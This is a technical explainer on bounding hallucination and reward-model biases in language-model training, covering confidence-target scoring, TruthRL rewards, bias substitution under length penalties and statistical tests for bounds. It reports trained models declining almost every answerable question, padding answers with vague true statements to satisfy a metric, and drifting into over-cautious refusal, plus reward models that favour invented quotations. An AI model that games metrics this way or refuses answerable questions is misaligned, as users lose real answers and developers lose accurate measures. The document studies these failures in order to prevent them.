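Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining produces some false statements even if the training text contains none. They start from a classification test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test by accepting a statement when its probability exceeds $1/|\mathcal E|$, where $\mathcal E$ is the set of plausible false statements. With $\mathcal V$ for the set of valid statements, the theorem is

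$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and $\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}$ is its error rate on the test. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and the total the training distribution assigns to them.

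The proof treats false statements that the model accepts separately from valid statements that it rejects. Each accepted false statement makes up $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, more than twice that share. The rejected valid statements have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ under the model. A calibrated model gives all rejected statements, valid and false, the same total probability as the training distribution does, so the probability that valid ones don't receive must go to false ones.

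Classification is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model that never saw a person's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The share of training facts that appear exactly once, $s$, is a standard estimate of how often an unseen fact will come up. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues show that with at least 99% probability

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

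where $N$ is the number of training examples and $|\mathcal E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. If 20% of birthdays appear once and $\delta$ is zero, the model must err at least 19% of the time with a billion examples. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is only 8%, because the correction term is larger.

"Calibrated" has a narrower meaning here than in the section on calibration error. It compares the model's probabilities with the training distribution at one cut-off, and doesn't concern the confidence the model states to users. A model that learns to say "I don't know" about obscure birthdays departs from the training distribution, so the theorem no longer implies that it must err, and its stated confidence can still be accurate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, accordingly lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable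 as a common misconception.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but rewarding only correct answers, whether in training or on a benchmark, encourages it to guess instead. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

The 2026 *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how accuracy rankings discourage improvements. GPT-5 answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and declined to give an answer if the two disagreed. Wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, and correct ones from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably prefer the version that declines, but an accuracy leaderboard would rank it lower.

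Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering with a chance $p$ of being right then pays if

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>t$$

At $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses $0.75/0.25=3$ points. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Targets of 0.5 and 0.9 give penalties of 1 and 9. Giving 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ for declining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

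Stating the rule in the prompt wasn't enough for four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They declined more often at higher targets, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores, which was worse than if they had declined every question.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured how reinforcement learning affects refusals, using mathematics problems that cannot be answered because information is missing or ambiguous. Standard training reduced refusals by more than 80% in some cases. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the model's tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. This teaches a model to notice defects in a question, which may not help it notice gaps in its own knowledge.

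### Rewards with three outcomes

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, address such gaps by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and also tried other rewards for declining. If declining earns $a$, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds $(1+a)/2$. These are the results for Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt:

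| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

When the reward for declining is −1, declining is as bad as a wrong answer, and the model almost stopped declining. A reward of 0.5 is equivalent to the 3-point penalty for a wrong answer. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct ones by 6.1, so about 63% of the answers the model gave up were correct, as expected if it stopped answering questions it had a 50% to 75% chance of getting right.

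The default reward also worked without retrieved documents. Averaged over CRAG and three datasets not used in training, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and its correct ones from 22.7% to 18.6%. The choice of judge made little difference. With three judge models, the trained Llama's rate of wrong answers on CRAG was between 18.2% and 20.2%.

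GRPO can cancel the effect of choosing a penalty other than 1. Suppose one of eight responses to a question answers and the other seven decline. After GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage is 2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9. Answering is then worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, whatever target the developer intended. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this, as it does with calibration rewards.

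A fixed three-outcome reward can also push a model into declining every question. *KARL* (2026) traces this to groups of responses that contain only wrong answers and refusals. These groups dominate what the model learns about declining, and each one makes refusals more probable. Once every response in a group is a refusal, the rewards are all equal and learning stops, even if the model could have answered the question. *KARL* proposes a reward that depends on which questions the model can answer. Wei and colleagues' Llama runs didn't collapse this way, so the risk probably depends on how hard the training questions are for the model.

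### The minimum answer rate

A hallucination bound needs a minimum answer rate beside it because a model can meet the bound by declining every question, and some trained models come close to doing so. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, a supervised method that relabels a training question with "I don't know" if none of 256 sampled answers is correct. On GSM8K's grade-school arithmetic problems, the resulting Llama model declined 91.3% and got 6.4% wrong. It would meet a 10% bound, but it solved only 2.4% of the problems, down from 83.0% before training.

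Their own method produced a similar result on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. Without retrieved documents, Qwen declined to answer 91.1% of the questions, got 5.3% wrong and got 3.6% right, so most of the answers it gave were wrong.

Written out, the pair of bounds is

$$\Pr(\text{wrong})\le b\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr(\text{answered})\ge m$$

A developer can enforce both with multipliers. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and $-\mu$ for declining. Answering then pays when

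$$p>\frac{\lambda-\mu}{1+\lambda}$$

Raising $\lambda$ makes the model more cautious, and raising $\mu$ makes it less so. Since both multipliers act on the same threshold, the two bounds can be met together only if a single threshold satisfies both. In the CRAG results, a reward of 0 for declining keeps wrong answers within a 20% limit while the model answers at least 75% of questions. If the minimum answer rate rises to 80%, none of the four settings meets both bounds, and in a training run both multipliers would keep rising. Larger multipliers won't help in that case, so the model needs better information or a better ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly.

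The minimum should apply only to questions that have an answer. Otherwise it pushes the model to answer defective problems like those Shi and colleagues used. Such problems need a separate test in which declining is the correct response.

### Long answers

A model can also meet a bound by saying less. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, the share of answers with at least one false claim depends on their length:

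| Claims per answer | Answers with a false claim |
|---|---|
| 30 | 79% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 2 | 10% |

If a model gets 5% of its claims wrong, a 10% bound on the share of answers containing a false claim would limit it to two claims per answer, without making either claim more accurate. The error rate per claim stays at 5% whether the model's answers are short or long, but a model can lower that rate by padding its answers with unnecessary true statements.

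Chen and colleagues observed this with a reward called VeriScore, based on the share of claims that retrieved documents support. Their own reward, which gives 1 only if the checker finds no contradiction anywhere in the response, did less damage to general answer quality. For Qwen3-8B:

| Training reward | False claims in biographies | Wrong answers, short questions (PopQA) | Win rate in general chat |
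|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 71.2% | 54.7% |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 43.6% | 42.2% |
| Whole-response check | 45.8% | 26.8% | 53.9% |

The VeriScore model tended to make vague, obviously true statements. The model trained with the whole-response check wrote shorter biographies, with 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but they contained almost as many correct claims (8.6 instead of 8.8). False claims fell from 21.2 per biography to 5.0. Removing claims at random would have left only about 4 correct ones, so the model learned to leave out mainly claims it was likely to get wrong.

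On PopQA, the same model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. When the prompt required an answer, the model was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't lost the underlying knowledge.

The reward doesn't prevent empty answers, because a refusal contains no contradictions and receives the full point. This is equivalent to setting $t=1$ in the confidence-target rule, where answering never scores higher than declining. Only the KL term keeps the model answering. When Chen and colleagues varied its weight, 0.001 led to short, uninformative responses, while 0.003 kept them informative. Yet their main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without this problem, so a developer can't assume that a weight that works for one model will work for another.

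A minimum number of correct claims would be a more direct safeguard. For example, a developer could allow at most five false claims per biography on average and require at least eight correct ones. Counting them means extracting and checking each claim, which is slow, but updating the multiplier requires those counts only on occasional batches.

### Rewards and enforced bounds

TruthRL, *KARL* and the whole-response check all change the reward, and the developer learns the hallucination rate only after training. On CRAG, a developer who needed at most 10% wrong answers would have to go beyond the four rewards tested and accept an unknown loss of correct answers. Chen and colleagues stop training if the score on any test of general ability falls by more than 10%, but this explicit limit protects capability and doesn't cap the hallucination rate.

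The closest example of an enforced bound comes from Kancheti and colleagues, who in effect set a 5% limit on false claims about images. As described earlier, the measured rate on test questions exceeded that limit. The constraint also set no minimum number of statements. The pair of multipliers proposed above would add a minimum answer rate, but none of these experiments tested it together with a limit on false claims.

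### Where leading models stand

The AA-Omniscience leaderboard gives the hallucination rate as a share of the questions a model didn't get right. When the leaderboard launched in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 28%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had more than three times that (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On the October 2026 version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the new version omits questions that had become too easy.

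A model can have a low rate on this measure without knowing much. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a low rate either. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had measured, at 57%, but its net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) was only 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly.

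The same arithmetic shows the trade-off among current models. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the October 2026 version, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gets about 22% of the questions wrong and answers about 90%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and leaves more than a third unanswered or only partly answered.

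With a limit of 10% wrong answers and a minimum answer rate of 80%, Claude Fable 5.1 would give too many wrong answers and Gemini 4 Carbon would answer too few questions. These questions are harder than most of what users ask, so both models would probably do better on ordinary prompts.

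## Checking whether one bound has worsened another bias

A model can shorten its answers by dropping caveats, and it can make fewer false statements by refusing more questions. Both are cases of bias substitution, which Lamparth and colleagues produced deliberately in the Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct runs mentioned earlier.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

They trained the model with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of general instructions. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored the answers. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each score for every 100 tokens in the answer, and ran each setting for 600 steps with four random seeds.

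Afterwards they gave each model 1,000 TriviaQA questions and had it state how likely its answer was to be right. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers against the reference answers. They also gave each model 1,000 MMLU questions and a sycophancy test, which counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user questions it.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
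| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training without the penalty left accuracy and calibration almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. At 8 points, all four TriviaQA measures had worsened by a statistically significant amount. At 4 points, the changes were at or near the edge of significance. Sycophancy showed no clear trend, perhaps because the starting model was already so sycophantic.

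The result that Lamparth and colleagues describe as overconfidence is mostly lost accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points at the highest setting. Of the extra 19 points, 15 come from more wrong answers and only 4 from higher stated confidence. Limiting stated confidence would have prevented little of this, and a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the harm.

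The cause of the lost accuracy is less certain. More refusals could explain it, since the judge would have marked them as wrong, but Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals. They consider an increase unlikely, and the rise in stated confidence is also evidence against one, but a count would have shown whether refusals increased.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at 8 points runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling 1,000 questions accounts for only about 3 points of error in either direction, so most of the spread must come from differences between seeds. A developer who trained once at this setting might see almost no damage, or far more than the average.

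These runs used a fixed penalty rather than a bound. A bound at the reference model's own level would have been 192 tokens, between the results for no penalty and for the 4-point penalty. An adaptive multiplier would have stopped rising around there, while the 8-point penalty pushed answers 22 tokens below the starting level. Much of the damage may therefore come from too large a penalty, but the experiment had no constrained run to confirm this.

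### Why the pressure moves

Part of the explanation is that reward models score confident answers higher. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, including the one used here, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When the correct answer had the hedge, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The length penalty also discourages hedging. At 8 points per 100 tokens, an eight-token hedge lowers the score by 0.64 points.

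The covariance formula from the first section makes this more general. Let $\pi$ be the policy trained without a penalty, $\phi$ the penalised feature and $g$ some other feature. If training reaches its optimum, a small penalty $\lambda$ changes the average of $g$ by about

$$-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(g,\phi)$$

where the covariance is among answers to the same prompt. If confident answers tend to be shorter, it is negative and the penalty raises confidence. If long answers contain more false claims, it is positive and the penalty reduces both problems at once. When the two features are unrelated, the second one stays put. It is therefore a little misleading to picture a fixed amount of pressure that must come out somewhere.

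A developer can also use the formula before adding a length bound to predict which other biases the bound may worsen. To do this, the developer can sample several answers per prompt from the unbounded policy and check which other biases are stronger in the shorter answers.

Lamparth and colleagues similarly compared length with sycophancy, using 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. By this measure, a length penalty should encourage sycophancy. But when the models gave a separate one-word verdict on the same posts, the verdicts weren't reliably linked to length, so this prediction depends on how one measures sycophancy.

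Bounding one bias can also lead to a bias other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues describe a retest of a fixed length penalty with PPO on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusal. This is some evidence that the problem isn't confined to one 3-billion-parameter model, but they show the refusals only through examples and don't compare their rate with an unpenalised policy's.

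### What a fixed test set cannot show

Developers often check a corrected reward model on an *audit set*, a fixed collection of prompts and responses such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues ask whether any score on such a set can reveal what the correction will do in training. They sort the possible results by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the policy trained on the original one:

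| True quality | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that audit scores cannot always separate these results, even if the scorer knows the true quality of every response. The proof uses an example with three features: length, a second bias, and true quality. The reward is their sum, and the correction removes length from it. The audit set stays the same throughout, so every score on it does too. Only the reference model changes, and with it the correlations between features in the model's own answers. With $\beta=1$ and features of standard deviation 1, the formula above gives these changes:

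| Correlation of length with second bias | Correlation of length with quality | Change in second bias | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Just above 0 | −0.5 | Just below 0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The second bias falls in two of these cases, but the classification counts the change as substitution because it has no target levels for the features. If the sign of the correlation were reversed, the bias would rise and the proof would still hold. A developer with bias bounds has targets, so they should record the direction of each change as well as its size.

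The theorem shows only that misleading cases exist, so audit scores may still be useful. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models on data with varying amounts of noise. The models' RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the quality of the policies that PPO produced from them. This correlation is strong enough for a first filter but too weak to justify approving a correction.

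A second theorem states that measuring quality and the other biases on the two policies' own outputs is enough to classify the result. This is nearly true by definition, since changes in those measurements define the classes. Classifying the result also requires a measure of true quality, and the choice of stand-in can change the classification. The main experiment is a case of harmful substitution when TriviaQA is the stand-in, but it looks neutral with MMLU.

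The theory assumes that both policies are exact optima of the KL-regularised objective and that someone has listed the biases that matter. It also covers only averages, in which opposite changes on different topics can cancel out.

Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 published works on correcting reward biases. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' retest. Twelve reported better quality from the trained or selected outputs but did not measure enough other biases to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, which changed in the main experiment. The survey shows that researchers have rarely looked for substitution, but not how often it happens.

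### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

A correction can even fail on the bias it targets. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point each to two answers to a simple question, 100 and 200 tokens long, and 3 points each to two answers to a complex question, 500 and 600 tokens long. Length makes no difference to the score within either question, but the *pooled* correlation between length and score, calculated over all four answers, is strongly positive.

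A straight line fitted to the four data points rises by 0.47 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line brings the pooled correlation to zero, but it also puts the longer answer to each question 0.47 points behind the shorter one, creating a preference for short answers. If the complex question had the lower scores, the same correction would create a preference for long answers.

GRPO and best-of-N depend only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so *One Bias After Another* warns that corrections built on pooled statistics may not carry over to best-of-N. Lamparth and colleagues tested this using the length correction by Huang and colleagues described earlier. They sampled 64 answers per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and used each of five reward models to select the best. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and from GSM8K.

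On AlpacaEval, the correction cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the correlation shrank on both sets of questions only for the oldest reward model, DeBERTa. For the other four models it grew in size in seven of eight cases:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
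| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

Among the four newer models, the correction produced a preference for shorter answers on AlpacaEval and for longer ones on GSM8K. The example above suggests a reason for the difference. Hard arithmetic problems probably get both longer answers and lower scores, which would reverse the slope of the pooled line.

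The effect on answer quality was small. On AlpacaEval, answers chosen with the corrected scores beat answers chosen with the original scores in 48.2% to 51.2% of comparisons. The win rate only partly adjusts for length, so differences this small are hard to interpret. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where the share of the AllenAI model's choices that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

A method from *One Bias After Another* did better. It finds the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long from short answers to the same question, and removes the component along that direction before the model computes its score. This brought the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval closer to zero in all five models. The method's win rate was above 50% for four of them and 46.2% for the AllenAI model.

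With GRPO, a developer can log the within-prompt correlation between length and reward at almost no cost.

### Searching for biases nobody has listed

A list of known biases will miss the ones peculiar to a given reward model. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use language models to search for them:

1. Show a language model several responses to a prompt with their rewards, and ask which attributes are more common in the high-scoring ones.
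2. Have another model rewrite responses to add or remove each attribute, changing as little else as possible.
3. Measure how much the attribute raises the reward on average, and how often a judge model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) prefers the version with it.
4. Keep the attributes that best combine a higher reward with a lower opinion from the judge. Ask for variations on them and return to step 2.

The search covered 20 topics and used the same Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues later used for training. It produced 17 candidates in 7 topics, and 10 of them passed a final test on new prompts with three different rewriting models.

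One of the ten was putting three spaces between words. The search went from spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward by 0.40 points, to repeated words, which lowered it by 0.76, and then to extra spaces between words, which raised it by 0.91. Triple spacing raised the reward less, by 0.41, but the judge preferred it only 3% of the time.

Another candidate, an invented quotation from an official, led to a broader test of made-up details. On questions about fictitious events, adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points, although the judge preferred the result only 16% of the time. A developer who trains against this reward model should therefore track hallucination even when bounding a different bias.

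Biases can be specific to a topic. Bulleted or numbered lists made no difference to the reward on a broad mix of prompts but added 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. The search should therefore cover the topics that users will ask about.

The search can't replace a check on length because its rewrites keep length roughly constant. That also makes it useful alongside a length bound, since the policy could adopt most of the attributes it finds without using more tokens. Someone still has to review the ten attributes, because they include suggesting a mental health professional to a distressed person who believes in a conspiracy theory, which many developers would want to keep.

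The search can find faults in the reward model that a policy may never learn to exploit. It also would not have revealed the result of the length experiment in advance, because expressed confidence was not among the 17 candidates. A developer should add the biases the search finds to a standard list, then measure every bias on that list in the policy's own answers.

### A procedure for checking

1. Before training, list the biases to track and the largest change in each that would be acceptable. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Accuracy on free-form questions, calibration error, hallucination rate and refusals belong on the list too.
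2. Train a comparison model without the bound, from the same starting point and with the same number of steps. Use several seeds for both versions if possible.
3. Have both models answer the same held-out prompts, several times each and without artificial limits on length. Measure every item on the list.
4. Compare the two models, with intervals that reflect differences between seeds as well as between prompts.
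5. If another bias has moved too far, loosen the bound and train again.

The comparison model is necessary because ordinary training also changes these measures. Comparing the bounded model only with the reference model would mix the effect of the bound with the effect of ordinary training. If a second full run takes too much compute, comparing best-of-N samples selected with and without a length penalty gives a rough preview. Samples from the reference model can also be reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, once with the original reward and once with the penalised one. This needs no training, but it becomes unreliable when the trained policy would favour answers that the reference model rarely gives.

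Step 5 also helps the developer diagnose the problem. If some looser bound gives better quality than no bound, the original bound was too tight. If every bound lowers quality, the feature was probably useful, as length is when questions call for detail, and the developer needs a better proxy.

Anyone publishing a general method should repeat these checks with at least two unrelated reference models, since the proof shows that the result can depend on which one is used. A developer training one particular model only needs to check that model.

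How often to run the checks is a matter of judgement. Lamparth and colleagues evaluated their models only after step 600, so we can't tell from their experiment when accuracy began to fall. Logging length, refusals and within-prompt correlations takes little compute, so it can be done for every batch. The full list of checks is worth running at each saved checkpoint, and again whenever the multiplier has risen sharply or the reward model has changed. With ten independent measures and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is about 40%, so a single surprising value is a reason to measure again before changing anything.

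### Bounding several biases at once

If the checks reveal substitution, the natural response is to bound the second bias as well. Each bias gets its own multiplier, and the policy trains on

$$r(x,y)-\sum_k\lambda_k\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

How much a second bound lowers the training objective depends on how strongly the two biases are correlated. Take the proof's Gaussian setting, with $\beta=1$ and a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence. Shortening answers by half a standard deviation with a length bound alone requires a multiplier of 0.5, and confidence rises by 0.25. Keeping confidence at its old level too requires multipliers of 0.67 on length and 0.33 on confidence, and the training objective drops by a third more than with the length bound alone. In general, adding the second bound multiplies the drop by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At −0.9 the drop would be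 more than five times as large, because the policy would have to produce short, hedged answers that it almost never writes.

Joint bounds can also conflict so much that no policy meets them all, and they don't prevent a decline in anything they leave unbounded. In the Llama experiment, a ceiling on stated confidence would not have prevented most of the damage, so the set of bounds should include a minimum accuracy on free-form questions. Enforcing that minimum requires questions with known answers among the training prompts. The constrained runs in earlier sections enforced up to five requirements at once, but none combined limits on length, calibration error and hallucination.

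An alternative is to remove several biases from the reward model before training. *One Bias After Another* finds one direction in the activations for each bias, makes the directions perpendicular so that no shared component is removed twice, and removes them together. This kind of correction worked for length, hedging and the position of an answer. Sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles were harder to remove, apparently because no single direction captures them. Even where the correction works, it changes the reward model's scores but doesn't limit what the policy does.

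The order of corrections can also matter. Lamparth and colleagues note that subtracting two linear effects from a fixed reward gives the same result whether the developer subtracts them together or one at a time. This no longer holds if the developer re-estimates the second effect after the first correction, or if either correction is non-linear. They also warn that removing linked biases together may discard useful information the biases share. The checks can show at most that none of the measured biases got worse, however many the developer bounds.

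## Testing whether the finished model meets its bound

A finished model may exceed a 10% bound on its hallucination rate in use, even if the rate was 8% in the last batches of training.

One reason is chance, since a model with a true rate of 11% will often have a measured rate of 8% in a batch of 64 responses. Selection makes this worse. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions during training, measures each on 300 fresh answers and keeps the one with the lowest rate. If all 20 have a true rate of 10%, the lowest measurement will typically be just under 7%.

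The prompts can also change. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that many models fit a finite training sample equally well but differ on other inputs. A deployed model can even change its own inputs, as a recommendation system does when its suggestions alter what people look for.

The rate also depends on how a service generates text. Suppose the policy gives one particular wrong answer to a question 55% of the time and declines to answer the other 45%. A service that always picks the most probable response will give that wrong answer every time.

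Testing on fresh prompts accounts for chance and selection. To cover changes in prompts and settings, the test has to resemble actual use, and the developer has to repeat it when use changes.

### An upper limit on the true rate

If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ test answers are hallucinated, the one-sided upper confidence bound adds a margin for bad luck:

$$U=\hat p+z\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

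For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.645. The model passes if $U$ is no higher than the bias bound:

| Measured rate | Answers | Upper limit | Result for a 10% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1,000 | 9.4% | Passes |
| 8% | 300 | 10.6% | Fails |

The failure means that 300 answers are too few to rule out a hallucination rate above 10%, not that the model's rate is above 10%. The 95% describes the test rather than the model, and means that a model with a true rate above 10% will pass at most about 5% of the time.

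The closer the measured rate is to the bound, the more answers the test needs. A measured 8% passes with about 500 answers, 9% with about 2,200, and 9.5% with about 9,300. Planning for more than these minimums is wise because a model with a true rate of 8% will measure above 8% about half the time. Such a model needs about 1,700 answers for a 90% chance of passing.

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which fails when hallucinations are rare. With no hallucinations in 100 answers, it gives an upper limit of 0%, while the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limit is 3%. For 80 hallucinations in 1,000 answers, the exact limit is 9.6%, so the model still passes. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a limit based on Hoeffding's inequality, which only requires the scores to lie in a known range. This limit is 11.9% for the same 1,000 answers, so the model would fail.

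Testing all 20 saved versions requires a further correction. If each has a true rate of exactly 10% and a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The developer can avoid this problem by choosing a version on one set of prompts and testing only that version on another. Otherwise, the usual Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the upper limit for a measured rate of 8% on 1,000 answers rises to 10.4%.

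For average length, the standard deviation of the lengths replaces $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. If 1,000 answers have a mean length of 380 tokens and a standard deviation of 250, the upper limit is 393, which meets a bound of 400. These calculations assume independent answers, so a developer should use one answer per prompt or treat all the answers to a prompt as a single observation. Calibration error isn't an average over answers, but a developer can calculate a limit for the gap in each confidence bin, using a stricter confidence level for each, and add up the limits.

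### Making the test part of training

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed that learning algorithms should come with a limit on how often they return an unacceptable result. For an algorithm $a$ that learns from random data $D$, the requirement is

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

where $g$ is positive when a solution shows too much of some undesirable behaviour, and $\delta$ is the risk the user accepts. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The person who designs the algorithm has to make the guarantee hold. The person who uses it only has to define the behaviour and choose $\delta$.

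In one demonstration, Thomas and colleagues used algorithms to adjust insulin doses for a simulated person with diabetes. An ordinary algorithm often chose treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it improved on the starting treatment with three to six months of data. The researchers say the framework can't prevent behaviour that the user never thought to specify.

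HC-RLHF, the method that Chittepu and colleagues developed, applies this framework to language models. It bounds the average harmfulness score from a cost model, as Safe RLHF does, but adds a final test:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set that plays no part in training.
2. Train the policy to be helpful under a pessimistic version of the constraint. If $C$ is the cost and $\tau$ the limit, the average of $C$ plus $K$ standard deviations must be at most $\tau$.
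3. Generate responses to the test prompts, score them with the cost model, and calculate an upper limit on the average cost. This uses Student's $t$ distribution, which at these sample sizes is almost the same as the normal formula above.
4. If the upper limit is at most $\tau$, return the model. Otherwise return "no solution found", in which case the developer might go back to the starting model.

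The pessimism in step 2 allows for the fact that training repeatedly adjusts the policy to the same prompts, which makes it look safer than it is. The margin depends on the batch size $B$ and the number of test prompts $n_s$:

$$K=\frac{4\,t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+\frac{2\,t_{1-\delta,\,n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

Here $t_{1-\delta,\,k}$ is the value that a $t$-distributed quantity with $k$ degrees of freedom stays below with probability $1-\delta$. With $\delta=0.1$, 128 responses per batch and 4,000 test prompts, $K$ is about 0.5. Training therefore targets an average cost half a standard deviation below the limit, although the final test needs a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. The larger margin makes the model unlikely to fail the test, but probably also makes it somewhat less helpful.

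Including the standard deviation also makes training penalise responses whose cost is far from the average in either direction. At $K=0.5$, once a response is more than two standard deviations safer than average, making it even safer increases its penalty.

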